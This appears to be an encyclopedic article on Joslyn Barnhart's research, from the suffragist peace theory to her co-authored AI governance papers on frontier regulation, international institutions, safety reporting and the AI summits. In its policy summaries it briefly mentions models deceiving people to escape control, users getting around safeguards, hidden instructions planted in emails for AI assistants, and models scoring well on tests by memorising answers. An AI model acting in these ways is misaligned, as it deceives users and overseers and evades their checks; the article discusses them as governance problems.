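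Men's attitudes may also have changed before women voted. Cohen and Karim describe American survey research which found that people with more egalitarian views about gender were less likely to support force, and that this was especially true of men. If men who were willing to share the vote were also becoming less willing to fight, countries that adopted women's suffrage might have become more peaceful even if women hadn't voted. Comparing suffrage with men-only reforms doesn't rule this out, because those reforms needn't reflect any change in attitudes towards women.

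### The world wars and the 2023 book

In *The Suffragist Peace* (2023), Barnhart and Trager added historical cases to the statistics. The theory is that women's votes make war less likely, though not impossible, where leaders depend on those votes. The most obvious objection is that the Second World War broke out after women had gained the vote in much of Europe and in the United States. But German women, who could vote in the 1920s, couldn't vote Hitler out in 1939 because Germany was by then a dictatorship.

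The book's American case is the presidential election of 1916. Women could already vote in some states, mostly in the West, and Woodrow Wilson's campaign presented him to them as the candidate of peace. Karim accepts the book's conclusion that women helped delay American entry into the First World War. The country entered the war in April 1917, only months after the election, so the delay may not have been long.

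The British case is the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Neville Chamberlain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Barnhart and her coauthors suggest that Chamberlain's belief that women supported him may have given him "the push he needed" to compromise. The example supports the claim that leaders pay attention to what they think women want. It also illustrates the danger in the bargaining model, since Hitler took the concession and then demanded more.

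Women don't always oppose war. Another review, *The peaceful case for giving women the vote* (Siegel, 2023), recounts that when the First World War began, Marguerite de Witt Schlumberger, president of the French Union for Women's Suffrage, told its members to put aside their campaign for the vote and hurry their loved ones to the front. She sent five sons herself. The book allows for this by limiting its claim to wars of choice. It says the gap between men and women can disappear when a country has to defend itself immediately or when the aim is humanitarian.

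Another chapter covers women's peace movements in Israel, Liberia and Japan. Karim objects that this is a different argument, because such movements may influence leaders even where women can't vote. The American Julia Ward Howe, for instance, campaigned for a Mother's Peace Day in the 1870s. Karim notes that it is unclear whether these early movements achieved anything. If they did, that would be evidence that women can affect foreign policy without the vote, though the vote could still increase their influence.

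### Which women, and why they differ

Karim's main criticism is that the book treats women as one group. Politicians are more likely to listen to some women than to others, and she thinks that in the United States and Europe they listen most to wealthy white women. Work, childcare or violence at home may also keep women from using their right to vote. Cohen and Karim had earlier made a similar point about the article, suggesting that leaders may respond only when women from the dominant group disagree with men. If they are right, suffrage should do less for peace where those women hold much the same views as men, which would be worth testing.

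Karim also says the book concentrates too much on the United States and Europe, since some researchers have found no gap between men and women in certain Middle Eastern countries. The 2018 draft found a weak result in Israel but clear gaps of 14 points in Egypt and 12 points in Turkey. In the United States, party loyalty doesn't explain the gap. *Gender Gaps, Partisan Gaps, and Cross-Pressures*, which uses surveys from 2006 to 2016, reports differences between men and women within both main parties.

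None of this shows that women are naturally more peaceful. The draft notes that its data can't separate biological sex from upbringing, identity or experience. It does suggest that a gap that had lasted for decades probably came from something equally persistent, rather than from women's jobs or education, which had changed a lot. But upbringing can also be persistent, so it remains a possible explanation.

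Evidence also suggests that the gap depends on what people think a war will do. Cohen and Karim describe a survey in Port-au-Prince, Haiti, in which the gap disappeared when respondents read that war might benefit women politically, as women's support rose and men's fell. This is compatible with the suffrage theory, which requires only that men and women disagreed when women gained the vote, for whatever reason. But it does mean that the effect of suffrage could fade if men's and women's interests or upbringing became more alike.

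The theory also explains little about women as leaders. The incentive it describes applies to a male prime minister who fears losing women's votes, and a female prime minister may have other incentives. Cohen and Karim review work suggesting that women in office may feel pressure to look tough, or may be penalized more for backing down because of stereotypes about indecisive women. Other researchers think opponents find women leaders' threats more credible and so avoid conflict with them. Counting wars under women leaders is therefore not a good test of whether women's votes promote peace.

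In her reply in the roundtable by Rathbun and colleagues, Barnhart said that women in her experiment on humiliation were less likely than men to support aggressive policies, but that the effect of reading about a humiliating event did not vary systematically by gender. If this is true more generally, women's votes should make a state less aggressive overall, but the state would still become more aggressive after a humiliation.

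The result somewhat surprised Barnhart, because psychologists have found that women care less than men about individual status and dominance. People may feel differently about their country's status than about their own. The experiment may also have missed a real difference, since it takes many more respondents to show that men and women react differently than to show that people react at all. She suggested studying how a state's concern for status changes as women gain political power, which would combine her two main lines of research.

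## The move to AI governance

Barnhart was working at Google DeepMind by July 2023, when two papers on AI policy listed the company as her affiliation. Earlier, according to an undated GovAI profile, she was a professor at Santa Barbara and GovAI's Applied Research Lead. It isn't clear when she took the GovAI role, or whether she left Santa Barbara as soon as she joined DeepMind. GovAI's *Team* page for 2026 still lists her as an affiliate. She is also a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

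Two of Barnhart's co-authors on *The Suffragist Peace*, a 2020 article about women's suffrage, also went from studying war to working on AI. Allan Dafoe was a professor at Yale until 2016. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* page, he studied peace among great powers, and reputation and honour as motives for war. He founded GovAI, which left the University of Oxford in 2021 (GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024)), and is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind. Robert Trager leads GovAI's work on international governance. GovAI lists *The Suffragist Peace* among its research papers. Barnhart knew people in the field before she joined it, but this doesn't show that either man caused her move.

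The index csauthors lists five AI papers under her name. Each has between 10 and 30 authors, so it is usually impossible to tell which ideas are hers.

### Regulating frontier AI

In 2023, many AI laws and proposals covered its use in risky settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that this approach would miss some of the worst risks from the most capable models, and that regulation should begin while a company is still developing a model.

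Barnhart is listed second of the paper's 24 authors, but the first six names are in alphabetical order. According to a note, she contributed editing, convening and detailed input and helped set the paper's direction, while three of the others contributed writing and research. The same note says that the authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

The paper defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. Dangerous capabilities might include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, or deceiving people to escape their control. The definition covers models that may turn out not to have such capabilities, because some of the rules have to apply before anyone knows what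 a model can do. It excludes narrow systems, such as one built to find toxic molecules. The makers of a dangerous narrow system usually know what they are making, so ordinary law can more easily hold them responsible.

This definition is awkward for regulators, who would have to judge how dangerous a model might be before deciding whether the rules apply to it. Some of the authors preferred to define frontier AI as development that aims at new and broad capabilities. The simplest test in the paper is a threshold for the computing used in training, for example $10^{26}$ operations. A company can calculate this figure before training starts, and one that can afford so much computing can probably afford to comply with the rules.

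The drawback is that training methods improve. If, hypothetically, they became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a model could match one at the original threshold with an eighth of the computing power. The paper therefore suggests the threshold could fall over time.

Frontier models are hard to regulate partly because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly. "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that other researchers dispute this. Even without sudden jumps, testers could miss a dangerous capability because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after its release, such as asking it to reason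 step by step or connecting it to a search engine. A test before release may therefore understate what people will be able to do with the model a year later.

Even a known capability is hard to restrict. Users can word their requests to get around a model's safeguards, and attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. The same skill may also be useful or harmful depending on who uses it, since a model that can write a company's internal messages can also write disinformation for a propagandist.

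Capabilities also spread quickly. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run. When Meta let selected researchers download its LLaMA model that February, users posted the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on several websites within a week. This makes the other difficulties worse, because a developer that discovers a dangerous capability after the weights have spread can't recall the copies.

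The proposed regulation has three building blocks. Companies, researchers and civil society would develop safety standards, which governments could later make compulsory. Regulators would learn about models from disclosures, audits and whistleblowers, who would be protected. To make companies comply, governments could use measures ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences.

A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a new medicine, which a company can sell only after testing it. The authors also consider licences to develop models, because thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release and companies often use models internally first. American law already places similar restrictions on experimental aircraft and research on some dangerous pathogens. The authors wanted licences only for the riskiest work and thought requiring them for the models of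 2023 could be excessive.

Under the proposed safety standards, a developer would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably it does what people intend, and outside experts would check the assessment. Depending on the risk, the developer would then release the model freely, release it with safeguards or withhold it. An assistant that helps design vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would evade them might be acceptable with strict safeguards, but one that can design a new pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture would not be.

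The assessment would compare the model with what people could already do without it, so repeating widely available information wouldn't count as a dangerous capability. The developer would run a lighter version of it regularly after release, perhaps every three months.

Licensing could protect the companies it is meant to restrain, because large companies can comply more easily than small ones and regulators may depend on them for expertise. The paper is open to this suspicion because employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write it. It discusses the problem and suggests subsidies for smaller developers, limits on regulators taking jobs at companies they regulated, and input from academics and civil society. These measures would help, but a government also needs its own experts to judge what companies tell it. The paper recommends hiring them but doesn't show how governments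 could compete with AI companies for staff.

The proposal also depends on frontier models remaining expensive to train. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that as long as only a few firms can build them, regulators can keep track of those firms without a huge increase in state capacity. Anderljung and colleagues accept that if millions of people could build them, it might be better to regulate how people use models and to defend against dangerous uses.

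The paper reached policymakers quickly. GovAI reports that witnesses cited it in testimony to both houses of the US Congress, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) refers readers to it for an overview of possible requirements. Some of this attention came from the same circle of researchers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gave the Senate testimony, co-wrote Barnhart's other 2023 AI paper with her.

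### Four international institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that national rules can't fully protect a country from AI developed or misused elsewhere. Governments may also regulate too little because they fear falling behind their rivals. Barnhart is the second of 11 authors. Only the last eight are listed alphabetically, which suggests that the first three, Lewis Ho, Barnhart and Trager, did most of the work.

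The paper proposes four institutions, which could be new or grow out of existing ones.

| Institution | What it would do | Existing example | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence and build agreement on AI's risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization | Slow decisions; reluctant states; choosing which systems to cover |
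| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spread of dangerous technology; lack of infrastructure and training |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Drawing researchers away from AI companies; getting access to models |

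The Commission would have far less research to draw on than its climate counterpart, whose recent assessment used 14,000 scientific papers. It would also have to choose between a broad membership, which makes findings more widely acceptable, and a smaller group of specialists, who could agree more easily.

The Collaborative would spread the benefits of AI, and it might also use advanced models to protect countries, for example by repairing weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A more basic difficulty is that a model that can find those weaknesses could also help an attacker. The paper suggests excluding states that are likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, but the cooperation of some of those states may matter most.

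Joint appointments might keep the Safety Project from drawing safety researchers away from companies. Access to models is harder to arrange because companies want to protect their most valuable property. Researchers can design many tests using a model over the internet, but they need the weights to study its internal workings. The paper suggests that some of this research could use older, less sensitive models.

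The Governance Organization would need states to join and to keep their promises. It could rely on states' own reports, as the Paris climate agreement does, or go as far as inspecting large data centres. A state might refuse to take part because it expects others to cheat or fears inspectors will learn its secrets. The authors suggest that members could restrict imports of AI from countries without certification, much as states refuse flights from countries that fail aviation standards. They also note that training an advanced model takes so much computing power that inspectors may be able to detect it.

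This last reply would become less convincing over time. The paper itself estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A model that cost \$100 million to train would cost about \$1 million four years later. Inspectors could still watch for the newest models, but they would find it much harder to stop others from reproducing an older model that was already dangerous. Inspections also address mainly the fear of cheating, but in Barnhart's account of prestige races, states compete even when they understand one another's motives.

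By late 2026 governments had adopted some of the ideas in both papers, but not the strictest ones. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law requires a licence to develop or release a model. Earlier in 2025, four of Barnhart's co-authors, including Anderljung and Bengio, had reviewed a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

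The closest international equivalents to the Commission are the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review by experts, and a scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025. National AI safety institutes cooperate on research and testing, but they have no shared laboratory on the scale of CERN. No international body has the power to inspect AI data centres. The historian Niall Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026) that neither the race between companies nor the race between two superpowers is "in any meaningful sense regulated". That is too strong for companies that have to follow European or Californian law, but it fairly describes the rivalry between states.

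### Reporting and testing

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for developers to share safety information. Barnhart is third of ten authors, though the names after Noam Kolt's are alphabetical.

Governments would receive the most information. Developers would tell them about a model's design, data and computing power, including plans for upcoming training runs. This information is commercially sensitive, so rival developers and independent experts wouldn't see it. But they would receive the same safety information as governments, including test results, accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of safeguards. For example, if someone used a model to break into a computer network, other developers would learn about the attack but not how its developer had trained the model.

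The line between the two types of information is not always clear. A technique that makes a model follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard, but it may also make the model more useful, and the company may not want rivals to have it.

Developers would receive reports only if they also contributed them. This would stop companies from benefiting without taking part, but it would give the weakest incentive to a careless company that doesn't much want other companies' safety information. A company could also contribute very little and still receive a lot, unless the rules specified how much it had to report.

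A duty to report bad test results can also discourage companies from looking for them. The paper suggests protecting companies from legal liability arising from their reports, while punishing false reports. Such protection would have to be narrow, or a company might escape responsibility for harm by reporting it. In a voluntary system, companies could instead pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith.

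When the paper came out in April 2024, an order by President Biden already required developers to give the US government information about models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same number *Frontier AI Regulation* had used as an example. But the order didn't specify exactly what developers should report, a gap Kolt and colleagues were trying to fill. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

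*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models. The paper lists Barnhart as one of three lead authors out of 19, and Dafoe as one of two senior authors. Barnhart's listing is the clearest evidence that she had a leading role in any of the five papers.

Google DeepMind separated development evaluations from assurance evaluations. Developers could run development evaluations regularly to find problems and improve the model. Before deciding whether to release it, the company ran assurance evaluations on the most important safety issues, using questions the developers hadn't seen. The company kept these questions secret because a model trained on them may do well by memorising the answers, and developers who keep working to raise one score may do so without making the model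 safer.

The hidden questions make the tests more trustworthy, but the company still chose the tests and stood to gain from releasing the model. Assurance evaluations therefore can't replace the outside scrutiny that *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended.

The company also tested at several stages. Problems are easier to fix early in development, but some harms become clear only when many people use a model. Testing a model alone can't show, for instance, whether a user will believe a false answer, so the authors also recommend experiments with people. As with Barnhart's earlier survey experiments, a weakness of these is that people may behave differently outside the study.

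The paper argues that researchers who study existing harms, such as bias, should work with those who study emerging risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, because they need many of the same methods. Neither group, for example, can simply translate English test questions into other languages, since many harms take different forms in different cultures.

### The AI summits

Governments held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and another in Seoul in 2024. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) advised governments on how to continue the series in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. The csauthors index dates the paper to January 2026, but the paper refers to the Paris summit of February 2025 as a future event, so it was probably written before then.

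Barnhart probably played a small part in the paper. She is listed 22nd of 30 authors, as one of the "secondary co-authors", and Trager is the senior author. The paper says that its authors don't necessarily agree with every recommendation.

Its main recommendation is to divide the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with governing the most advanced AI. Its members would be chosen for their AI capabilities, expertise or regulation, and might include the United States, China, India, the European Union and about a dozen other countries. Leading AI companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would be open to more countries and would cover how AI could serve the public interest.

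The core group would choose hosts two years ahead, and the past, current and next hosts would plan together. The host would set the agenda for Track 2, but the Track 1 countries would set their own.

The authors argue that a small group can reach agreements more easily, and that no other forum focuses on the most capable systems. Countries outside Track 1 could still take part in wider discussions at the United Nations and elsewhere, but they would have little say in agreements meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI, which would affect them too. Ho and colleagues had warned in 2023 that when a few countries form a decision-making club, it may be harder to persuade others to join later.

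The summits became broader instead. The Paris summit covered subjects such as culture and the future of work, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in February 2026 and emphasized AI's benefits for development. The summits are still roughly annual, as the paper advised, but they have no separate core track for advanced AI.

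Barnhart was apparently in Paris during the summit. A conference programme there lists her as a speaker in a session on harmonising approaches to AI security, probably held on 11 February 2025, the summit's last day.

A separate track might have addressed Britain's complaint that the declaration said too little about national security and global governance. It would probably have done less to win over the United States, whose vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation of AI.
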